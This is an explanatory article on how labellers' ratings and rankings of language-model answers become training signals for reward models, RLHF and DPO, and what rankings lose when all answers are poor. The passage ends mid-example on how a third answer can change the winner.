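# Ranking or scoring AI answers: what is lost when labellers compare several poor answers

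## How ratings and rankings of answers become a training signal

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer requests in ways people find useful. Much of this further training uses people's judgements of the model's own answers. These people, called labellers, are mostly contractors who follow written instructions, and they give two main kinds of label. A rating, or score, is a number that a labeller gives to one answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. A ranking orders two or more answers to the same prompt (the user's request) from best to worst. A ranking of only two answers is called a pairwise comparison.

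A rating is a judgement of an answer's absolute quality, or level, by a fixed standard, regardless of the other answers. A ranking records only the order of the answers from best to worst. The top answer may be excellent or only the least bad of a poor set, and the label is the same in both cases. How much this matters depends on how developers use the labels.

### Sampling and judging the answers

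The process starts with a prompt and several answers to it. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software draws from them at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to rank between four and nine such answers at once. Answers can also come from different sources. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) mixed summaries of Reddit posts from the current model, its earlier version and weaker systems with the summary written by the post's author.

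Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had labellers pick the best of four answers because larger sets spread the effort of reading the prompt over more answers. A full ranking gives even more comparisons because it breaks down into pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give thirty-six. In each pair, the preferred answer is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". But the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all into one dataset, the model they were training overfit after a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt together.

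Some projects collect both ratings and rankings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe an Nvidia dataset whose labellers first scored each of two answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. The labellers then said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They had no option for a tie, but were to pick "Neither response is valid" when both answers were so bad that naming a winner was pointless. Wang and colleagues left those labels out of the data.

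Developers can also turn ratings into pairs. They take the highest-rated answer to a prompt as the chosen one and pick a lower-rated answer at random as the rejected one.

### From labels to a trained model

People are too slow to judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the labellers. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that produces a number instead of text.

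How the reward model learns depends on the kind of label. Training reduces a loss, which measures how wrong the model is. For ratings, this is usually a regression loss, the squared difference between the model's number and the labeller's score, averaged over all the answers. If the labeller gave a 4 and the reward model puts out 2.5, the loss on that answer is 2.25. A reward model that fits the ratings perfectly reproduces the labellers' scores, including their absolute level.

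A comparison gives the reward model no score to reproduce, so developers need an assumption that links rewards to choices. They nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model (1952), which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other. When the first answer's reward minus the second's is d, the chance that the first is preferred is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 50 per cent when d is 0, 73 per cent when d is 1 and 88 per cent when d is 2. The Bradley-Terry loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the chance that the reward model gives to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by 1 and 1.31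 if it trails by 1. Training therefore raises the chosen answer's reward relative to the other's, most strongly when the reward model has ranked the pair the wrong way round.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so rewards of 4 and 3 produce the same loss as rewards of 7 and 6. Developers therefore have to choose a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all rewards so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the human-written summaries.

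Once developers have a reward model, they can use it in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from. The other use, best-of-n, needs no further training. The system samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Developers can also skip the reward model and feed scores straight into reinforcement learning. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes an experiment in which an AI labeller scored each answer from 1 to 10 and the score served as the reward.

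Two further methods train the language model directly on the labelled answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given answers. A developer with a ranking can fine-tune on the top answer, but this discards the rest of the ranking. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), uses both answers in a pair. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model itself. In place of a reward, it uses the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under a fixed reference copy, multiplied by a constant. Each step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, most strongly where the model still has the two in the wrong order. When the model that produced a dataset is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first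 use SFT on the chosen answers to obtain the reference copy.

### Why rankings became the usual choice

Christiano and colleagues established the approach with simulated robots and Atari games. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. They asked for comparisons instead of scores mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons.

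"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports a test in which a program that knew the true reward replaced the human. One reward model was trained on the program's comparisons and another, by squared error, on the true reward totals. On the robot tasks, the comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the totals were hard to fit. On the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better. The test shows how easily a network learns from each format, but it reveals little about human labelling, because a program that knows the true reward never gives inconsistent scores.

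Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models and reported the same experience in a footnote. In their early experiments, people asked to give an absolute number struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Stiennon and colleagues also addressed their choice of comparisons in a footnote, which cited another study. The researchers who established the practice therefore based it largely on their experience in the laboratory.

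The reasoning is still plausible, because labellers share no scale. Each has to decide alone what a 4-out-of-7 answer looks like, whereas a labeller comparing two answers can judge each against the other. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) survey the evidence in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and report that scores take more mental effort than comparisons, vary more between labellers, and shift with the order in which the answers appear. They also acknowledge that scores are far more expressive, and that comparisons don't record how strong a preference is.

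Carefully collected ratings work better than this history suggests. Wang and colleagues trained regression and Bradley-Terry reward models on the same prompts and answers, then tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known better answer. The best regression model scored 93.0. The best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7, and one that started from the regression model reached 93.7. The two formats were therefore about equally good at producing a correct order. RewardBench counts how often the better answer gets the higher reward, so it does not test whether either model's rewards reflect how good an answer is in absolute terms.

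Rankings remain the norm. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook describing practice as of 2026, that developers commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as additional information about each answer. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings. The labeller's form often has five or eight grades, from "A much better" to "B much better", but developers usually reduce the result to chosen and rejected before training. Many products also collect a thumbs up or down on a single answer. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, finds that binary preference is the most common form of feedback and identifies few public datasets that keep whole rankings. It is harder to establish how the leading companies collect their labels. Lambert calls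 this one of the most opaque parts of the process, and knows of no openly released model whose makers have published all their human preference data together with the methods behind it.

The same survey includes evidence for the practice. Its analysis of HelpSteer3, a later Nvidia dataset, finds that binary preferences already contain most of the information needed to recover the labellers' combined preference, and that scores add only a little. But the combined preference is also relative, so the analysis doesn't measure how useful scores are for showing that both answers were bad.

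### Two labellers and four poor answers

Suppose a user asks how to appeal against a tax bill, and a model gives four poor answers. A lenient labeller and a harsh one each score all four from 1 to 7. The last column shows the scores the project would have recorded if the harsh labeller had scored only answer A and the lenient one had scored the other three.

| Answer | Lenient labeller | Harsh labeller | Harsh scores A, lenient scores the rest |
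|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Both labellers put A first, but in the last column A is tied with D and below B and C. A reward model trained by regression on that column learns to score A below B. Turning the scores into pairs does not help, because the chosen answer would be B or C and the rejected one could well be A. DPO would then lower the probability of the answer both labellers liked best.

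If the model does well on a second prompt, the lenient labeller might score its four answers 7, 6, 6 and 5. The order and the gaps between scores are the same as in the poor set, but the worst good answer, at 5, scores higher than the best poor one, at 4.

With these two sets it is possible to separate three claims that people easily run together when they object to labels on poor answers.

One claim is that a ranking doesn't record how good the answers are overall. Even a single labeller who is perfectly consistent and makes no errors produces the same ranking for the good set and the poor set. The Bradley-Terry loss treats the pair scored 4 and 3 exactly like the pair scored 7 and 6. SFT on the top answer trains the model to imitate the 4 just as it would the 7, and best-of-n returns A if these four answers are its only candidates. The information is lost because labellers rank each set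 separately. If all eight had been answers to one prompt, a single ranking would have placed every good answer above A.

A ranking can be accurate even though it doesn't record how good the answers are. A is better than D, so a model that learns to write A instead of D has improved. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the others, and that models can still learn from sets in which every answer is wrong, provided the labels are good.

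A separate claim is that labellers score poor answers inconsistently. One gives A a 4 and the other gives it a 2. This is an objection to ratings and doesn't affect the ranking, since both labellers put A first. It matters because scores are the obvious way to restore the level of quality that a ranking leaves out. Part of the inconsistency is easy to correct. The lenient labeller's average over the four poor answers is 3 and the harsh one's is 1.25. Subtracting each labeller's average from their scores in the last column gives 0.75 for A, 0 for B and C, and −1 for D, so A is first again. But the correction works only if the harsh labeller has scored enough comparable answers to have a meaningful average. It also removes the level, which was the reason for wanting scores. And it can't recover differences lost at the bottom of the scale, where the harsh labeller gave B, C and D the same 1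 although the lenient one saw a difference between them.

The remaining claim is that the order among poor answers is unreliable. This is false in the example, because the two labellers never contradict each other. It would be true if a third labeller checked the sources, found that A had invented one, and ranked C first. A better scale would not resolve that disagreement. The project would need more labellers for each set, or clearer instructions on which faults count most. If neither helped, it would have to discard the pair.

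Labellers often disagree in this way. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four answers, so guessing would give 25 per cent agreement. On two of their tasks, they agreed among themselves about 60 per cent of the time, but with their hired labellers only 38 and 46 per cent of the time. They attributed the difficulty to pairs of similar answers, which have no clear winner. Poor answers are not always similar, though. The lenient labeller places A and D two points apart even though both are bad, and two excellent answers can be almost impossible to tell apart. A small quality gap (the difference in quality between two answers to the same prompt) may therefore do more than low quality to make a ranking unreliable.

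## Theory: what a ranking leaves out, and when training does not need it

Even if labellers rank every set of answers correctly, their rankings don't show how good the answers are overall, and often don't show how large the quality gaps between them are. Reinforcement learning can work without the overall level, but it depends on the gaps.

### Why rankings cannot reveal the level

Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. In this notation, the Bradley-Terry chance that a labeller prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

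P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

If we add the same amount f(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x, the difference in the exponent becomes [r(x, y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + f(x)], and f(x) cancels. The amount can differ between prompts. The old and new rewards give every possible comparison the same probability, so no number of comparisons can show which of them is right.

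Longer rankings don't help either. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to several answers, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the labeller picks the best of four answers, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. At each step, an answer with reward r is picked with probability e^r divided by the sum of e^r over the answers still available. Adding f(x), which depends only on the prompt, to every reward multiplies the top and bottom of that fraction by e^(f(x)), which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some f(x). The tax-appeal answers that the lenient labeller scored 4, 3, 3 and 2 could just as well have rewards of 7, 6, 6 and 5, or of 104, 103, 103 and 102.

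The usual shift, which sets the average reward of human-written answers to 0, doesn't solve this. It adds the same constant to every reward in the dataset, but f(x) is a separate unknown for each prompt. If the tax answers were 3 points too high relative to answers to other prompts, they are still 3 points too high after the shift.

In practice a single neural network scores all the prompts, so it can't set each f(x) freely. If answers with invented sources lose many comparisons, the network may learn to deduct points for invented sources, and may then give low rewards to every answer in a set where all of them contain one. A reward model trained on rankings can therefore learn something about the level. But this depends on how the network generalises, and the loss doesn't correct errors in the level.

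Comparisons between answers to different prompts would change this, because f(x₁) and f(x₂) don't cancel. If there were enough of these comparisons to link all the prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset would remain unknown. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, find no theoretical advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt. Comparing answers to the same prompt is still the common practice, and a labeller might struggle to say whether an answer about tax is better than a recipe.

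### Why the optimal policy does not need the level

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the rewards are used for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proposes treating the ambiguity as harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result.

Reinforcement learning passes this test. Researchers call the language model in training the policy, and write π(y | x) for the probability it gives to answer y. Training aims for the highest average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model. The constant β sets the strength of this penalty. The best policy under this objective is

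π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the rewards multiplies the numerator by e^(f(x)/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, and the policy stays the same.

Suppose the four tax answers are the only possible ones, the reference model gives each a 25 per cent chance, and β is 1. If the answers are poor, with rewards of 4, 3, 3 and 2, the best policy gives them about 53, 20, 20 and 7 per cent. If they are good, with rewards of 7, 6, 6 and 5, the numerators and Z(x) are all about 20 times larger, so the percentages don't change and the policy moves just as far towards the best answer.

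*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the formula holds if the policy is flexible enough to treat as an arbitrary function. A real network can't adjust its answers to each prompt independently, but the cancellation doesn't require that flexibility. Adding f(x) raises every policy's average reward on prompt x by exactly f(x) and doesn't change the KL penalty, so the best policy is still the best, even among the limited set that a network can represent.

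Best-of-n needs even less information. Sun and colleagues note that picking the best of several sampled answers requires only the correct order, so the reward model can stretch or squeeze the gaps between rewards without changing which answer is picked. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps affects how often the policy chooses each answer. If the rewards of the four tax answers were 5, 3, 3 and 1, the order would be the same, but the best policy would choose A 78 per cent of the time instead of 53.

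The policy that training produces also differs from the best policy in theory. Z(x) covers every possible answer, but the DPO loss covers only the answers in the dataset. If training lowers the log-probabilities of both answers in a pair by the same amount, the DPO loss doesn't change. The loss also doesn't directly control which other answers gain the lost probability.

*ECHO* (2026) shows that a model can learn to rank answers almost perfectly and still be unusable. Its experiment trained the language model Llama-2-7B on ranked lists of four items from a driving task. On 600 new lists, the trained model put the right item first 99.5 per cent of the time, but when it generated text, it mostly repeated one meaningless token (a piece of text). Fourteen of 17 base models from different families collapsed in a similar way, although Llama-3.2-3B was a clear exception. The paper's full title attributes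 the collapse to "common-mode hidden offsets"; in engineering, a common-mode signal affects several channels equally. The rate of collapse may be different for chatbot answers.

### Uses that need the level

Several other uses fail the test, because reward functions that differ only by f(x) lead to different decisions. Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from an ambiguous object inherits its ambiguity, so a developer can't recover a level missing from the rankings by processing the rankings alone.

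One such use is supervised fine-tuning on the top answer. Its loss is the negative logarithm of that answer's probability, with no second answer to subtract. If the four answers came from the model itself, fine-tuning still moves it towards its own best attempt. A fault that all four answers share would cancel in a comparison, but here the model learns to imitate it. If the answers came from a weaker system, the model could get worse. A developer needs to know the top answer's level of quality to decide whether to use it or have someone write a better one.

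Filtering a dataset also requires rewards that are comparable across prompts. Suppose a developer wants to keep the best answers from the poor tax set and from a good set on another prompt. The true rewards are 4, 3, 3 and 2 for the poor set and 7, 6, 6 and 5 for the good one, so a cut-off of 4.5 keeps all the good answers and none of the poor ones. Rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 for the good set would fit the rankings equally well, but with those rewards a cut-off of 2.5 keeps three poor answers and no good ones.

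The level also matters when a system can refuse to answer or say that it doesn't know. Best-of-n always returns an answer, so the system has to decide separately whether the best candidate is worth returning. This means comparing the candidate's reward with the value of not answering, and f(x) shifts only the reward. But if labellers rank "I don't know" alongside the other answers to the prompt, f(x) shifts all their rewards equally, and the order is enough to decide.

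Shifting all of a reward model's scores by the same amount leaves its rankings unchanged, but it can change which answer wins when several rewards are combined, depending on the formula. Suppose one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores safety. Answer A gets 4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while B gets 2 for each. A leads by 1 on the sum, but B wins if the developer uses the lower of the two scores to prevent helpfulness from making up for poor safety. Lowering both helpfulness scores by 3 would not change the helpfulness ranking, but A would then have 1 and 1, and B would have −1 and 2. A would still lead by 1 on the sum, but it would now win on the lower score as well. Any non-linear combination, such as a product or a minimum requirement, can have this problem.

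Progress over time is similarly hard to measure. If two models answer the same prompts, the share of comparisons the newer one wins is meaningful without an absolute measure of quality. But a model that beats its predecessor 80 per cent of the time may still give mostly poor answers. Average rewards don't solve this. A developer can subtract two models' averages if the same reward model scored both on the same prompts, because f(x) cancels. If the prompts differ, or the reward model was retrained between rounds, the difference may come only from a change in f(x).

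### How much rankings reveal about the gaps

Unlike the level, the size of a gap can show up in comparisons, provided that labellers sometimes disagree. If p is the share of labellers who prefer y₁, the Bradley-Terry formula rearranges to

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If labellers always rank the answers in the same order, the estimated gaps between the rewards are infinite, and the developer learns only that the gaps are large. Rewards of 4, 3 and 2 fit these rankings, but so do 4, 3.9 and −50.

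Preference datasets rarely contain enough repeated comparisons to estimate p. Sun and colleagues contrast them with chatbot arenas, where people compare answers from competing models and each model has one overall score. One arena collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 for each model. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to infer the size of a gap from similar pairs elsewhere in the data.

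This inference is least accurate when one answer nearly always wins. Raising the estimated share from 50 to 51 per cent changes the gap by only 0.04, but raising it from 98 to 99 per cent changes it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should involve answers that are fairly close in reward. But labellers are most likely to misorder such pairs, so the pairs are useful for estimating gaps only with enough labels to average out the mistakes.

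Even a perfect estimate of p may not measure how much better one answer is than the other. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives two pairs of answers where nearly everyone would agree on which is better. The losing answer has an obvious spelling mistake in one pair and dangerous medical advice in the other, but the Bradley-Terry model assigns both pairs the same gap in score.

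They also prove that no training method that uses only the order within each pair can always find the best model. In their example, model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and model B is better by 0.2 on each of two other prompts. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is far more valuable overall. The overall quality of the answers doesn't affect this result, because adding 50 to every answer to the medical prompt would leave A's advantage at 100. The data lack a common scale for gaps on different prompts.

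The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't show how often training selects the wrong model. But real training trades some prompts off against others. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the overall loss fell, but 27 per cent of the examples ended with a higher loss.

Whitfill and Slocum measured the gaps directly by asking labellers, for more than 25,000 pairs, how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. The labellers reported that this took only about 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing a winner. On pairs held back for testing, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on the choices. The first model had the advantage of training on the same kind of label that the test used, but the difference should still have been small if the choices had already contained the size of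 the gaps. The amounts still don't show how good either answer is, because a labeller might pay a lot to replace a terrible answer with a bad one.

### Reward collapse

Reward models can also lose the differences between prompts through long training. Suppose rewards must lie between 0 and 10, and a reward model trains until it fits every ranking as closely as this range allows. For each prompt, it then gives four ranked answers the rewards that minimise the total Bradley-Terry loss over their six pairs. This calculation does not depend on the prompt or on how good the answers are, so the rewards are always about 10, 6.7, 3.3 and 0.

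This outcome, in which every prompt gets the same spread of rewards, is called reward collapse. It is wrong for a factual question with two correct answers and two incorrect ones, which should get two high rewards and two low ones. It is also wrong for four poor answers that barely differ. The best of them gets 10, the same as the best answer in an excellent set, and reinforcement learning then favours it over the others far more than the real differences justify.

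Complete collapse happens only if the network can fit each ranking separately. Stopping training earlier reduces the risk, because the network then relies more on patterns that many prompts share. Developers can also vary the loss function from prompt to prompt, but then they need another way to decide how widely to spread each prompt's rewards.

### When the majority prefers the less valuable answer

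So far, the order has been correct, but Casper and colleagues give an example in which comparisons produce the wrong order. Evaluators always value type A answers at 1. They value type B answers at 10 in 40 per cent of cases, but in the other 60 per cent they overlook what is good about the answer and value it at 0. A therefore wins 60 per cent of comparisons, even though B is worth 4 on average and A only 1.

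More comparisons won't correct this, because they only confirm the 60 per cent share. The Bradley-Terry model converts that share into a score about 0.4 higher for A, although B's average is 3 higher. Casper and colleagues explain that comparisons favour a high median over a high average, and B's median is 0.

Something similar could happen with the tax appeal. Suppose answer B mentions a little-known ground for appeal that most labellers don't recognise. Scores would preserve the high value that a minority gives it, but so would a record of how strongly each labeller prefers the winner. If A wins by 1 in 60 per cent of cases and B wins by 9 in the other 40 per cent, B leads by 3 on average. Here too, the ranking leaves out the size of the gaps, which can be recorded without absolute scores. Whether the average is the better guide depends on who is right. If the ground for appeal doesn't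 exist and the minority were fooled, the majority's choice is correct.

### When comparisons are more informative than quality labels

Absolute labels can lose information too. If labellers mark each answer only as good or bad, and all the answers are bad, they all get the same label, even when a comparison could show that some are better than others.

Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, prove a version of this for a statistical problem. The task is to estimate an unknown parameter of a probability distribution from random samples, each labelled good or bad. A sample is good if its probability density under the true distribution is above a threshold. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown centre, the density is never higher than about 0.40, so with a threshold of 0.5 every sample is bad, and the labels add no information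 beyond the samples themselves.

Comparisons remain informative because the threshold, like f(x), cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The sample closer to the centre has the higher density, so it is preferred. If a sample at 2 is preferred to a sample at 5, the centre must be below 3.5. With n samples, the error of an estimate that uses these comparisons shrinks roughly as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for an estimate from the samples alone. A hundred times as much data therefore cuts the error to about a hundredth instead of a tenth.

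In other cases, quality labels are more informative than comparisons. For example, the density of an exponential distribution falls steadily from zero, so the smaller of two samples is always preferred, whatever the parameter is, and comparisons reveal nothing about the parameter. The cutoff between good and bad samples does depend on the parameter, so quality labels are informative as long as some samples are good. Jourdan and Flammarion conclude that neither kind of label is more informative in general.

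The result assumes that the labels contain no errors, that the same parameter determines both the samples and their quality, and that the statistician knows the mathematical form of each. These assumptions are strong, and language models and their labellers meet none of them exactly. When the noise in the quality labels follows the logistic function, the standard estimators return to the slower 1/√n rate. The result establishes that the order of uniformly bad items can still contain useful information, but only for comparisons that are always correct. Labellers who compare several poor answers may not come close to that accuracy.

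## Theory: how inconsistent judgements of poor answers distort scores and orders

Inconsistent scores and unreliable orders affect training in different ways, and several of the mistakes behind them are just as likely with good answers.

### Labellers who use the scale differently

Subtracting each labeller's average corrects for one who is always harsh, but labellers can differ in less regular ways that this doesn't fix. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) imagine two reviewers where a 0.2 from the first means the same as a 0.1 from the second, but a 0.3 from the first means the same as a 0.9 from the second. They cite the programme chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and found that it did significant harm.

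Wang and Shah prove that keeping only the order of each reviewer's scores, as many researchers conclude we should, throws away information. They allow the reviewers' scales to differ in any way, provided that each reviewer gives the better of two items the higher score.

In the simplest case Wang and Shah consider, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither reviewer has compared the items, so there is no ranking to use. A guess is right half the time, and choosing the item with the higher score can be just as bad. If one reviewer's lowest score is above the other's highest, the generous reviewer's item is always chosen, and half the time it is the worse one. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats guessing in every case, but a partly random rule does. This rule chooses the higher-scoring item with probability (1 + w)/2, where w rises from 0 towards 1 as the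 gap between the scores grows. One option is w = gap/(gap + 1).

Suppose a project sends one of tax answers A and B to the lenient labeller and the other to the harsh one. If the lenient labeller gets A, A scores 4 and B scores 1, which is the right order with a gap of 3. If the harsh labeller gets A, A scores 2 and B scores 3, which is the wrong order with a gap of 1. The rule picks A 87.5 per cent of the time in the first case and 25 per cent in the second, so on average it is right 56 per cent of the time.

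The rule works because the gap is larger when the order is right. A's lead over B is 3 in one case and −1 in the other, which adds up to 2. If each labeller had scored both answers, A's leads would also add up to 2 (4 − 3 plus 2 − 1). Those leads are always positive when A is better, so whenever one case gives the wrong order, the other gives the right order with a larger gap.

Wang and Shah extend the result to ranking many items in full, where each reviewer scores one random pair. If every true order is equally likely beforehand, their method is more accurate than any method that uses only the rankings. But when different reviewers score each of two items, comparing the mean or median scores can be no better than guessing, however many reviewers there are.

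The improvement over guessing is small. In one simulation, the rule made about 25 per cent fewer errors than guessing when both reviewers were accurate, and about 9 per cent fewer when one of them added 1 to every score. Always choosing the higher score would have made no errors in the first case, but would have been no better than guessing in the second. Wang and Shah had careful reviewing in mind, such as peer review, and they warn that people who spend very little time on each question may give scores that contradict their own rankings.

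### Ties and reversals at the bottom of the scale

Wang and Shah's assumption also fails at the bottom of the scale, where the harsh labeller gave B, C and D a score of 1 each. If the lenient labeller had also given B and D the same score, say 2, the right and wrong gaps would both be 1, and the random rule would be no better than guessing. This loss of differences at the bottom of a scale is called a floor effect.

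Rounding causes similar problems elsewhere on the scale. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) analyses Likert ratings, where people choose a whole number, usually from 1 to 5. It starts with the favourable assumption that a labeller has an exact value between 0 and 5 in mind and rounds it up. Two answers with different values then get the same rating if those values round up to the same number.

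Averaging these ratings can reverse the labeller's true preference. Suppose every answer from model X is worth 0.9, while half of model Y's answers are worth 0.1 and the other half 1.1. X is better on average, with a mean of 0.9 compared with Y's 0.6. But the labeller rounds up, so all of X's answers get a 1, while half of Y's get a 1 and half get a 2. Y's average rating is therefore 1.5 and X's is 1. A reward model trained by regression would learn the same reversed order if it could tell X's answers from Y's but couldn't tell Y's better answers from its worse ones.

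Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that the worse model gets the higher average score when the amount rounding adds to its average exceeds the amount added to the better model's by more than the true gap between them. Rounding adds less than one step to any answer's score, so this can happen only when the models' true averages are less than one step apart. Two models that give only poor answers are often that close, as are two excellent models.

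Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales because a finer scale reduces the rounding. But labellers may still use different parts of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, one may give only scores from 0 to 10 and another only scores from 90 to 100. Their scores are safe to average if they agree on the best and worst possible answers and on the score for each. In translation, a correct and an incorrect reference can serve as these two answers, but open-ended tasks have too many different good answers for this to work.

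Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had 90 crowdworkers give Likert ratings to stories by four sizes of GPT-3 and by human writers. Each crowdworker read stories for five prompts. Based on earlier research, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected five results, such as each model doing better than the next smaller one. The ratings produced only two of the five. When the crowdworkers instead estimated the chance that one system was a better writer than another, all five appeared. This doesn't show that ranking individual answers would have worked, because the expected results were themselves an assumption and the crowdworkers were comparing whole systems. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky doubt that ranking answers would always be enough, because a system that wins most comparisons may still be worse if it sometimes fails catastrophically.

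Scores can also bunch at the top. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) reports that users gave 44 per cent of about 3,600 chatbot conversations the highest rating, 5. When an expert re-rated 50 of those conversations, 27 got a 4 or lower.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that comparisons avoid these problems of scale, including biases that drift over time. However, comparisons contain less information. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) conclude that comparisons give smaller errors only when they are sufficiently less noisy than scores. How noisy they are depends on how close the answers are.

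### How often labellers get the order right

If labellers behave as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, they order two answers correctly about 73 per cent of the time when the reward gap is 1, but only 55 per cent when it is 0.2. The Plackett-Luce model gives the corresponding figures for four answers:

| Rewards of the four answers | Best answer placed first | Whole order correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 64% | 31% |
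| 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 33% | 7% |
| All equal (guessing) | 25% | 4% |

These errors occur because the answers' rewards are close together. Only differences between rewards matter in both models, so labellers would make just as many errors on four excellent answers with gaps of 0.2. Poor answers can also have very different rewards. If one poor tax answer leaves out a form and another tells the user to ignore the bill, their rewards might be −1 and −4, and labellers would order them correctly 95 per cent of the time.

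Adding labellers improves accuracy, but only slowly when the gap in reward between two answers is small. With a gap of 1, a majority vote of five labellers is right 88 per cent of the time. With a gap of 0.2, even 101 labellers are right only about 84 per cent of the time. Mistakes about close answers matter less, though, so labelling close pairs wastes effort more than it damages the model. A developer who follows a single label loses 0.09 in reward on average when the gap is 0.2 (a 45 per cent chance of losing 0.2), and 0.27 when the gap is 1.

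Two poor answers can be hard to compare even when labellers see a large difference between them. For example, one answer to a tax question may invent a source while another gets the deadline wrong. If half the labellers think the invented source is much worse and half think the wrong deadline is, the comparisons split evenly, and the Bradley-Terry model gives both answers the same reward. It would do the same for two answers that everyone found almost identical.

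*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a labeller's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is or which fault they care about most. Its reward models output a range of possible values for each answer instead of one number. A wide range indicates that people judge the answer by different standards.

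One test of whether comparisons can reveal conflicting standards used a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm. The reward model's data did not mark which was which. The answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in value on the helpfulness half alone and 77 per cent on the harm-avoidance half alone, but only 53 per cent on the mixture. Comparisons can therefore show that standards conflict, at least when the conflict is as sharp as this one, but not which standard is right.

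The conflict also affected an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture. On 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, it scored the harmful answer above the safe one. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer and used the low end did so on 13 per cent, and was only slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness.

### How a third answer can change the winner

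Disagreement can also make the result depend on which other answers are in the set. Suppose three labellers rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. The table shows how many labellers prefer each row's answer to each column's.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

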